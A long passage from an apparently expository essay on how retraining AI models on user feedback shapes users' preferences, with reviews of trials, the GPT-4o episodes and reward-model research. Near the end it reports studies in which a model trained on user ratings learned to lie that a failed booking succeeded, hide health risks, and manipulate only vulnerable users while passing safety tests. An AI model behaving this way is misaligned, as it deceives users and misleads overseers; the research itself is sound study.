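The Owner's advantage also depends on the next model reproducing exactly what the Owner selected, as it does in the paper's equations. If the next model instead learned only from outputs that had passed both selections, then with large batches, each round would multiply an output's odds by e raised to the sum of its two scores. The output with the highest total would win, whoever selected first, even if neither side ranked it top.

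The paper's test of disagreement is hard to interpret on this point because the paper gives two different ranges for what the Owner wanted. GPT-2 wrote short texts for an Owner who wanted few words and a Public that wanted 5 or 6, and the average settled at around 4. That is a compromise if the Owner wanted 1 to 3 words, as in the description of the set-up, but a win for the Owner if the range was 3 to 4, as in the caption to the results.

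Changing how the selections are combined can preserve diversity. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* shows that selecting data with several reward functions can mitigate collapse, and disputes the idea that only real data can prevent it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, finds that a model can keep a stable balance when different preferences select the data together instead of in turn.

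In the two-reply example, suppose half the selected data comes from people who lean towards warm replies by 0.2 and half from people who lean towards cool ones by 0.2. If warm replies become very rare, the first group multiplies the share of warm replies by about 2.7 and the second by about 0.37. The average is about 1.5, so warm replies recover. Cool replies would recover in the same way if they became rare. If the groups selected one after the other, the two factors would multiply to 1 and rare replies would stay rare.

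But this balance depends on the groups continuing to disagree. Wei and colleagues sketch an extension in which several groups use one model and each group's preferences drift towards its output, but they leave open whether the groups stay apart. Their rule implies that the groups converge if they all adapt at the same speed. Every group moves a fraction a of the way towards the same average, so the difference between any two groups shrinks by that fraction each round. With a = 0.1, about half the difference is gone after seven rounds. Once everyone wants the same thing, a slight imbalance between warm and cool replies can grow again, as it did with a single group.

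### Whether it matters which stable point wins

Having several stable points may not be a problem. People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and neither group is mistaken. Most tastes in food and music also depend on what someone happened to grow up with. If every stable version has users who are content with it, a developer that ends up at one of them has arguably wronged no one. Insisting on a single answer doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because someone has to choose the reference data or penalty that produces it.

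The worry is that whoever chooses the reference data is then choosing what people will want. In the Wei model this is almost literally true, because preferences end up equal to the average of the output. Wei and colleagues treat the reference data as a tool for steering the outcome. In one experiment, the simulated user wanted airplanes, and the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output or more. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the user never selects any of these four classes. If a third of each batch is reference data, each class must then make up about 24% of that third. The resulting reference data contained the four protected classes, a few cars and no airplanes. After 20 rounds, each protected class was above 8%, whereas a balanced reference set that made up half of each batch had left all four below 8%.

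A developer could use the same calculation to protect political opinions or reliance on the assistant, though few people would object to using it to protect frogs. It would set a minimum for how much users come to want these things and how often they see them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is neutral about what it preserves and that someone could use it to filter out particular content. They ask for transparency about the choice.

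As with versions A and B earlier, users' approval afterwards can't settle the choice between stable points. Measured satisfaction may even be highest at the worst ones. In the Wei model, users who have settled with a generator that makes only airplanes get an average reward of 1, the maximum. With ten unrelated classes in equal shares, the average reward is 0.1, because users who like a bit of everything are only partly satisfied by any one picture. A developer that compared these end states by average reward would therefore conclude that the collapse to airplanes was better for users.

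The comparison with driving is convincing for things people would have been indifferent to beforehand, such as how an assistant signs off, but weaker for things they would have cared about. Someone who would have objected to becoming dependent on an assistant has a complaint about the version that made her dependent, even if she no longer wants to make it.

A developer can test how much the outcome depends on its choice of starting version. It could start two groups of users on clearly different versions, retrain each version on its own group's choices, and see whether the two converge. If they do, that is some evidence that the outcome doesn't depend on the starting version, though it may still depend on reference data or a penalty that both groups share. If they remain different, the developer can't determine from the data which version to give everyone else.

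## How much models change preferences, feedback and evaluations

Wei and colleagues assume that users come to want whatever they get, while Hardt assumes that part of what they want never changes. Researchers have begun to use randomised trials to test how closely real users fit either assumption. In these trials, people talk to an assigned assistant for weeks and then say what they want.

### Trials that last for weeks

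*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes the trial closest to the warmth example, because the researchers could adjust an assistant's warmth in small steps. They multiplied a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers, by a factor λ and added the result to a language model's internal activity while it wrote. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and took an interest in the user as a friend would. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to one of five settings and had them chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

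In the first conversation, people rated the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used a warm setting rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their earlier answers. They had also felt 6 points sadder each week when the conversations ended.

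This effect seems to require repeated conversations. The researchers gave another 1,506 people a single conversation with a model. A month later, those who had talked to a warm model were not significantly more likely to want AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. More warmth also didn't always increase people's intentions to seek companionship, which peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1.

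In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to have 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They asked people whether they would choose to talk to an AI about a personal issue and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so people could choose both.

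| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT daily, so if daily use alone or a month of AI news had changed people's answers, the last group's answers should have changed too. The topics people discussed with it seem to have mattered more than how often they talked.

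The trial had no group that didn't use AI, so it can't show the effect of using an assistant. The groups also differed before the trial began, by 11 points between the first row and the last. Random assignment would rarely produce so large a gap if the groups were about equal in size. Dropouts and exclusions may be the reason, since the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but they couldn't adjust for everything that affected who stayed.

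They also found that people whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. The validation could have won them over, but people who were already warming to ChatGPT could equally have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how readily an assistant agreed with its users. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a version of GPT-4o that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no AI. People in the three AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks, many about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends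 and family.

People were still more inclined to consult friends and family than the assistant, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming version than with the neutral one. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it is a difference between groups. We can't tell from the surveys how much any one person's inclination changed, because the one before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly ones asked about the assigned chatbot. The difference appeared early and lasted, as you would expect if people found the affirming version more pleasant to consult from the start.

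People who used the affirming version were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. The assistant may have raised the standard they held other people to, and the statistical analysis gives this some support. If so, exposure to a model can change what people want from things other than the model.

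In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles for three turns each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They didn't offer this choice to people who had just spent three weeks with a single style, so their results don't show whether being agreed with makes people want more agreement. A developer would need to know that to draw the response map for this trait.

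### Taste, learning, habit and dependence

A person's choices can change without her taste changing. She may have learned something about the options, formed a habit that makes the familiar assistant take less effort, or become dependent, so that she wants the assistant more while getting less from it. Strictly speaking, a change in taste would remain even if she knew just as much about every option and could switch without effort.

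Shi and colleagues found strong signs of learning in two shorter experiments. They asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. People who had wanted a human but got an AI rated its emotional support much higher afterwards, about as high as people who had chosen the AI had rated it beforehand. Habit is unlikely to explain this change after only five minutes.

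Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent and progressively redirect people away from human connection, but by their own counts, most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human stranger and became more willing to do it again. The share of this group preferring an AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it, while the share among those who talked to an AI barely changed, from about 68% to 70.1%. (The questions differed slightly, since the first was about a particular experience and the second about a future one.) Those who talked to a stranger also found the stranger much less judgemental than they had feared.

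The UK trial offers the best evidence of dependence. Over the month, 45% of participants came to both like and want the assistant more, but 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Warm settings made the second pattern somewhat more common, with one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm setting instead of a cold one. Warmth had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health over the month.

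I would not put much weight on the 23% figure. The researchers measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and the ratings rose mainly in the last week, when the trial was about to end. Some people may have been sorry to lose a pleasant routine. A behavioural test was also inconclusive: 44% of participants took extra time at the end to say goodbye to their assistant, but those with warm settings weren't significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones.

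Having people stop using the assistant for a few months would help separate these explanations. What they had learned should mostly last, a habit should fade, and someone who was dependent might feel worse at first and then better. The three long trials measured what people wanted only while they were still using their assistant or just as they stopped.

The distinction also affects how a developer should use the answers. If people choose an assistant more often because they have found that it gives good support, their later choice is better informed than their earlier one. If they choose it because switching would mean learning a new set of quirks, the preference could disappear after a few weeks with another assistant.

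### The replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI unintentionally tested how people judge a new version against an old one when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, posted on X over nine days. Two researchers coded every post against ten categories. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Most of the rest fitted no category.

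In the posts, people judged GPT-5 against GPT-4o. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others had spent months learning how to prompt the old model and had built their work routines around its answers. Even if GPT-5 was the better model, it could have been worse for them on the day it arrived, just as users of version 8 in the warmth example would at first dislike version 4.

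Some of the anger was about having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%). The share was 52% among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these, too few for a precise figure. People who complained about losing an option might have switched to GPT-5 happily if OpenAI had kept the old model available.

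None of this can measure how far GPT-4o changed anyone's preferences. The posts came from 381 accounts, about four posts each, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. The 27% is a share of protest posts, so it can't be used to estimate the share of ChatGPT users who were attached. Lai also points out that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

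Even a representative sample of posts couldn't show whether GPT-4o changed people's preferences, because nobody recorded what these people wanted before they used it. OpenAI would have faced the same protest whether one user in a hundred had always wanted a warm, chatty assistant or had only come to want one during a year of using GPT-4o.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, studied the episode by testing whether the models really differed. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They repeated each conversation five times per model and had a language model score all 2,100 replies against a clinical rubric. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.115).

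Other scores did change. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding advice that should come from professionals (9.28 against 9.70). In a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 on crisis detection in the early turns. Keeman and Keeman conclude, without having asked any users, that users mistook this shift in caution for a loss of empathy.

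The test is too weak for its similar empathy scores to support the view that people protested more out of attachment to a familiar model than because the new one was colder. It didn't include GPT-5, the model people were complaining about. All three models it did include scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. The scripted user also said the same things whatever the model replied, whereas a real person who found the replies cold might have changed the subject or left. And someone might miss a model's humour, or the way it used their nickname, even if the new model was just as empathetic in the clinical sense.

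Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning newcomers to use either GPT-4o or a less warm model for a few months, then having both groups compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. If both groups preferred GPT-4o, its style would be the more likely explanation. If only the group that had used GPT-4o preferred it, exposure would have produced the preference.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the April 2025 update

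The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user feedback changing a model in a way its developer didn't intend. The update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

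A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favour flattery over frankness. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings score the flattering answer two points above the frank one. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on thumbs ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With 60% on the primary signal, it trails by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a signal that is useful at a low weight can become harmful at a slightly higher one.

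Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide launches tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday. It has since said that it will block a launch over problems of this kind even when the evidence is only qualitative.

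In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people who briefly tried three styles chose the one that agreed with them, which may explain why the test users approved. Asking the same users again later might not have helped, because people in the three-week trial continued to feel better understood by the affirming assistant.

The episode shows ratings changing the model, which is only half of the loop. The other half would be people rating flattery higher after getting used to a more flattering assistant. OpenAI doesn't report whether this happened, and a few days of exposure were probably not enough to tell.

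### When dissatisfied users leave

Feedback can also change because different people are giving it. Suppose an assistant has 50 users who want a warmth of 8 and 50 who want 2, so the average preference is 5. The developer ships a warm version, and each month 2% of the first group and 10% of the second stop using it. After a year, about 39 of the first group and 14 of the second remain, and the average preference has risen to 6.4 although nobody has changed their mind. A developer that looked only at the averages would conclude that its model had made people want more warmth. Training the next version on the new average would drive away more of the people who wanted less.

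*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a loop of this kind with language models. In one experiment, a model learned to continue news articles from 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning examples. The left-leaning articles represented the group that the model serves badly. In each round, the model wrote continuations and the researchers trained the next version on them, reducing the left-leaning share to mimic users gradually leaving.

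They then used a classifier to label the political leaning of each version's continuations of a balanced set of test articles. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71% over three rounds. When the researchers reduced the left-leaning share in the same way but trained on real articles, the share of right-leaning continuations rose only to 60%. So about a quarter of the rise occurred without any machine-written text, and the rest came from training the model on its own output.

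The shrinking group made the bias grow faster when each version started from the previous one, but made little difference when each started from the original base model. Keeping the data from earlier rounds in the training set slowed the growth of the bias.

In a mathematics task where hard questions stood in for the underserved group, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions narrowed. This may have happened because accuracy fell more on easy questions, rather than because it improved on hard ones. Wang and colleagues note that keeping old data helps preserve mathematical ability, which implies that the loop erodes it.

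The experiment doesn't show how quickly real users leave when an assistant serves them badly, because the researchers, who say they had no access to preference data from live products, set the rate themselves. That rate is needed to work out how much a model changes the feedback it gets, and OpenAI's account doesn't give it either. Developers could measure it from their own records by checking whether people who give a thumbs-down are less likely to return, and whether the topics they asked about become rarer in the next round's data.

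### Judges that move with the model

When language models act as judges, they may favour their own writing. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning, and found this bias in all of them. When the models repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers, the answers became more fluent but the bias grew. Using larger models or giving them accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

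Those models are now several generations old, and Xu and colleagues examined models judging their own answers. For a developer that uses version 5 to grade version 6, it matters more whether a model also favours related models. This seems likely, since successive versions often share training data and a writing style, but a bias towards a model's own answers doesn't prove it. Wording can also sway judges, whether or not the models are related. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier work in which apologetic phrases shifted judges' preferences about safety by up to 98%.

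A judge that favours its relatives by a constant amount would flatter every new version equally, and a developer could at least compare one round with the next. A bigger problem arises if the developer also updates the judge. Suppose a judge gives 10 points to replies exactly as warm as its own and takes off one point for each point of difference. The developer starts with a warmth of 4, and each new version is one point warmer than the last:

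| Round | Warmth of the new version | Score from a judge that stays at warmth 4 | Score from a judge built on the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The fixed judge's scores fall by one point each round, so the developer can see that something is changing. The updated judge gives a 9 every round because it has changed as much as the model has.

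Users' changing tastes can hide drift in the same way. Suppose people always want one point more warmth than they have. Each new version in the table then beats its predecessor in a side-by-side test, so the developer can report four wins in a row. But users of the first version, which had a warmth of 4, wanted a warmth of 5. They would have preferred that version to the last one, which has a warmth of 8 and is three points from what they wanted instead of one.

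The UK researchers used a fixed yardstick to measure how real models have changed. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had a single judge, GPT-4.1, score how hard each reply tried to build a relationship. On a ten-point scale, the scores rose by almost a point a year. If the researchers had used a judge from each model's own year, part of this rise might have disappeared. (A fixed judge still has its own tastes, and GPT-4.1 may have been kinder or harsher to models from its own developer.)

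Their trial has a subtler version of the problem, because each participant rated only one assistant. Ratings of the cold settings rose over the month. Participants may have come to like a cold assistant, or they may have lost their sense of what a warm one would be like and begun to use the scale differently. The gap in helpfulness ratings between warm and cold settings stayed about the same, which is evidence against a general change in how people used the scales. They may still have changed how they rated engagement.

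To detect drift, a developer needs a fixed reference point, such as an old judge, an archived version of the model, or a panel of people who haven't used the recent models. Product decisions can remove these reference points. OpenAI has since moved to retire GPT-4o, and a developer that permanently shuts down a model can no longer ask people to compare it with its successors.

### Whether any of these studies measures b

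None of these studies estimates b, the feedback strength, for users of language models. Each shows that exposure is followed by some difference in what people say they want, but estimating b requires measuring the same trait in both what people received and what they want, such as warmth received and warmth wanted.

The UK trial comes closest. Its warm and cold settings were on average 1.5 apart on a dial that runs from −1 to 1, which is three-quarters of the range. The intention to seek AI companionship differed between them by about 6% of its scale. Dividing 6% by three-quarters gives about 0.08. Using this as b would be a mistake, because someone could become more likely to seek out an AI companion without wanting it to be warmer.

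The trial also suggests that a single value of b may not be enough, because wanting rose with warmth up to λ = 0.5 and then fell. If the warmth people want follows a similar curve, b is positive for cool assistants and negative for very warm ones, which would make it hard for warmth to increase without limit.

The same researchers had already used a method that could measure b. In a preliminary study, 297 people chatted with four assistants at once, each at a different setting, and ranked them by preference. Researchers could give this task to people who had just used an assistant at a known setting for four weeks. If those who had used −0.5 favoured 0.1 on average, and those who had used 0.5 favoured 0.4, b would be 0.3 over that range.

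Four weeks may be too short to show the full effect, though. If people's wants move half the remaining distance each month, a b of 0.3 measured after one month means a long-run b of 0.6. A trial also adds a few minutes a day with one assistant to whatever else people use, and about half of the participants in the ChatGPT trial already used it several times a week. The short duration and the small change in exposure would both make a trial underestimate b. Novelty could have the opposite effect, if people briefly like a style and then lose interest.

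The published results therefore don't show whether b for warmth is nearer to 0.05 or to 0.5. In the warmth example, plain retraining would come very close to the best version if b were 0.05, but would stop well short of it if b were 0.5.

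## Whether training follows users' preferences or steers them

When the feedback strength b is large, retraining stops well short of the best version, so a developer may want to train for the best version directly. That requires accounting for how a version affects what people want, which creates an incentive to change what they want. Ordinary retraining does not create this incentive.

### One gradient with two terms

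Training changes a model in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, or *gradient*. As in the earlier comparison of versions 6 and 4, the slope of the long-run loss has two terms:

slope of L(h, w(h)) = (slope in h, with w held fixed) + b × (slope in w, with h held fixed)

The second term passes through the response map and measures what the developer would gain or lose because changing the version changes what users want.

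Retraining uses only the first term because its data are past ratings, which the next version can't change. Programmers can get the same effect within a single calculation with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing the slope. Training with only the first term can settle only at a stable point, while including both terms makes it a search for the performative optimum.

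The second term pushes people's wants in whatever direction lowers the loss. In the warmth example it makes the assistant cooler, because the loss includes a penalty for dependence. But suppose h is the length of an answer in hundreds of words, users want w = 3 + 0.5h as before, and each extra hundred words costs the developer 1 in computing bills. The loss is then (h − w)² + h. A developer that drops the second term settles on 500-word answers when its users want 550 words, while one that keeps it settles on 400 words when its users want 500. Keeping the term widens the gap between what users want and what they get from 50 words to 100, but the total loss falls from 5.25 to 5, because people who get short answers come to expect less and are cheaper to serve.

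Keeping the second term also requires a value for b, which nobody has measured for a chat assistant. In the warmth example, the true value is 0.5. A developer that estimates 0.2 ends up with a warmth of 5.5, which is slightly better than the stable version. A developer that estimates 0.7 ends up with a warmth of 1.3 and a long-run loss of 12.8, which is worse than the loss of 12 from ignoring its influence altogether.

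### Forecasts that settle only where they are accurate

Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that dropping the second term keeps a forecaster honest. They consider an AI system that forecasts events its own forecasts can influence. Its developer scores it with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

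Let x be the forecast and R(x) the event's true chance once people have seen it. With squared-error scoring and a stop-gradient on R(x), the slope of the expected score is

2(R(x) − x)

This is zero only when R(x) = x, so training can settle only on an accurate forecast. Other strictly proper rules multiply R(x) − x by a different factor, but the conclusion still holds if that factor is positive. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the paper that grew out of this work, extends the result to events with more than two outcomes. It also shows that repeated small steps reach a nearby accurate forecast if R changes slowly enough near that forecast.

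In the earlier election example, the candidate's chance was 1 − 2(x − ½)², where x is the forecast, and a forecaster that fully corrected each error swung ever more widely. A forecaster that corrects only half of each error goes from 50% to 75%, 81.3% and then 80.9%, which matches the candidate's true chance. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence on the result does best by forecasting 72%, which makes the true chance about 91%. This forecast is wrong by 19 points, but its expected squared error is 0.12, against 0.15 for the accurate one, because a forecast closer to 50% makes the result more certain.

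Treutlein and Hudson also describe the forecaster as two parts playing a game. One part picks the forecast and the other updates the forecaster's beliefs about the world. If each responds to what the other is currently doing, the only equilibria are accurate forecasts. If the forecasting part moves first and anticipates the other's response, it picks the performative optimum, as with the 72% forecast.

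When the target is users' preferences, the argument implies that training which takes those preferences as given can settle only on a version its own users would choose. Such training doesn't reward the model for making people want something easier to supply. But it can still change what they want. In the warmth example, retraining moves users from wanting a warmth of 7 to wanting 6, and would do so even if the change were bad for them.

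It also does not select good stable points over bad ones, so when there are several, the outcome can depend on the starting version. Treutlein and Hudson count this as a safety advantage, because a system that chose among accurate forecasts might do so to further a goal nobody intended. They expect the approach to be safer if the only accurate forecast is safe, or if a randomly chosen accurate forecast would probably be safe. They also warn that the trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

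A forecaster may also be honest because it has too little influence to gain much from misreporting. In one model of a prediction market, traders take their own influence into account, but a trader with a small share of the money can barely move the market's forecast and so reports something close to the truth. Similarly, a developer has little to gain from steering people who use its assistant for ten minutes a week alongside three other assistants.

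### How choosing between versions brings the second term back

A stop-gradient affects only the calculation that contains it. Developers also compare finished versions and keep the ones with the best results, and those results reflect any effects the versions had on their users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the algorithm doesn't act on it.

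In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, a method called population-based training. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round hadn't changed.

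This sometimes happened even when the replacement took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already benefiting from that earlier cooperation. A developer could make a similar mistake by comparing satisfaction among long-time users of two versions, since each version would get credit for tastes it had already produced.

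They also simulated a news service whose readers grew more interested in whatever it put at the top. Population-based training made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can amplify them. They tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs among copies of the environment, so that the effects of each program's choices fell on another program. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

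Meta's week-long A/B tests of engagement select versions in a similar way. A version that made people want to talk to it more within that week would pass more easily, even if that effect hadn't counted in training. Moving people between versions every day would weaken this advantage, but then nobody would get used to either version, so the test couldn't measure how people respond to a version they're used to.

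### Influence that comes before the rating

Retraining doesn't take into account how a version affects later rounds of ratings. But if a reply influences a user before she rates the conversation, her rating reflects that influence.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk people out of the trip. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly, so the model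 learned to leave out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

The researchers also tested a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss the problem. The researchers had another model write hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, so real users might be harder to tell apart.

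The countermeasures they tried helped only partly. Mixing safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using a language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

The simulated users rated responses the same way throughout, so these experiments show a model exploiting existing weaknesses rather than giving people new preferences. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the setting with harmful actions is unrealistic. But training on user feedback can have related effects in a real product. Five months after their paper appeared, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it was too flattering.

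A developer could reduce a model's incentive to influence ratings by asking people to rate a different reply from the one they received. Treutlein and Hudson point to a 2020 proposal called *decoupled approval*, in which the system independently chooses which action to take and which to ask about. A reply that wins a user over may lead her to rate other replies more highly, but it earns no extra reward for doing so. The method wouldn't stop a model from learning to flatter people who already like flattery.

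### Influence on the reward model

A new version's answers also affect the next reward model, which learns from people's judgements of them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a leader–follower game, with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower. They argue that standard training goes wrong because it drops the second term of the gradient, which accounts for how the language model's answers change the reward model.

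A simplified version of their most basic case shows how this can happen. Suppose answers differ only in the number of compliments, y, and people value an answer at 10 − (y − 2)², so they like two compliments best. The reward model can learn only a single score φ per compliment, so it scores an answer at φy. Training maximises φy − y²/2, where y²/2 is the penalty for moving away from the original model, which gave no compliments.

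With φ fixed, the best choice is y = φ. If the developer refits the reward model gradually, y and φ both settle at 3. The reward model then scores these answers at 9, which is what people think they are worth. But it would score an answer with two compliments at 6, although people would value it at 10. The reward model is correct about every answer in its data, and its error about the better answers persists because the language model never writes them.

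If φ is fixed, the slope of the training objective at y = 3 is φ − y = 0, so training stops. But with fewer compliments, people would value the answers more, and the refitted reward model would give a higher score per compliment. Taking this into account, the slope is −5, so the model should pay fewer compliments. The optimum is about 1.3, where people value the answers at 9.6 instead of 9. (It is below 2 because of the penalty.)

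Gauthier and colleagues derive the same two terms for much larger models. They show that counting the influence on the reward model is equivalent to giving each answer an *effective reward*:

effective reward = reward model's score + steering term

The steering term estimates how much the language model's average score would change if a given answer had slightly more weight in the reward model's training data. If the reward model overrates an answer but people judge it accurately, training on their judgement will lower the answer's score, so the steering term usually counts against that answer. Without this term, training can lead to what the researchers call *alignment collapse*, in which the language model moves towards overrated answers and retraining the reward model on those answers reinforces the errors.

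The exact term isn't always helpful. It favours any answer that raises the reward model's scores, whether or not they are accurate, so, as Gauthier and colleagues note, an answer gets a bonus if it leads the reward model to overrate it. They prove that standard training reaches a suboptimal point in one simple case, but they don't prove that accounting for the influence always gives a better result.

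Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization*, accounts only for how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. The correction grows with the reward model's error. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 8 and people would score it 5, while another gets 7 from both. If the correction removes half the error, the scores become 6.5 and 7, and training picks the second answer. A developer usually doesn't know people's true judgement of every candidate answer, so the researchers also propose an estimate. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the method treats that answer as still overrated by the reward model.

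### What the experiments found

In a small simulation, Gauthier and colleagues found that standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. But standard training did much better when they gave the reward model a larger network or kept all its earlier data, so leaving out the steering term does not always cause collapse.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 steps and tested it on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model judged the answers. The model trained with a correction based on the simulated judge's true preferences beat the model with standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256, with 121 ties. The model trained with the estimated correction won on 242 and lost on 201, with 374 ties.

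The larger advantage may not come from foresight, because that correction used the simulated judge's scores to choose between answers during training, and standard training didn't have access to them. The estimated correction gives a fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. The simulated judge was also a frozen copy of the original model that scored answers by the probability it gave them. Since the researchers compared the trained models only with one another, the results don't show that standard training made the original model worse.

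Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied standard training over four rounds. *Overoptimisation* means raising a reward model's scores without producing answers that people prefer. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a second reward model, with 70 million parameters, on these choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

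In the first round, the language model's answers got worse as it moved far from its starting point. Once the KL divergence (a standard measure of how differently two models write) passed about 200, their average score from the large reward model was negative. When each round restarted from the original language model, the average stayed positive even at that distance by the fourth round. Improvements levelled off after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

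The small reward model did best when it learned from the judgements from all rounds, rather than only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Combining several reward models helped little at first, but with 160 million parameters each, some combinations did almost as well as pooling all the data. Restarting the language model from its original state in every round was the safest choice. When the researchers sampled the judgements and continued from the latest language model instead, it couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

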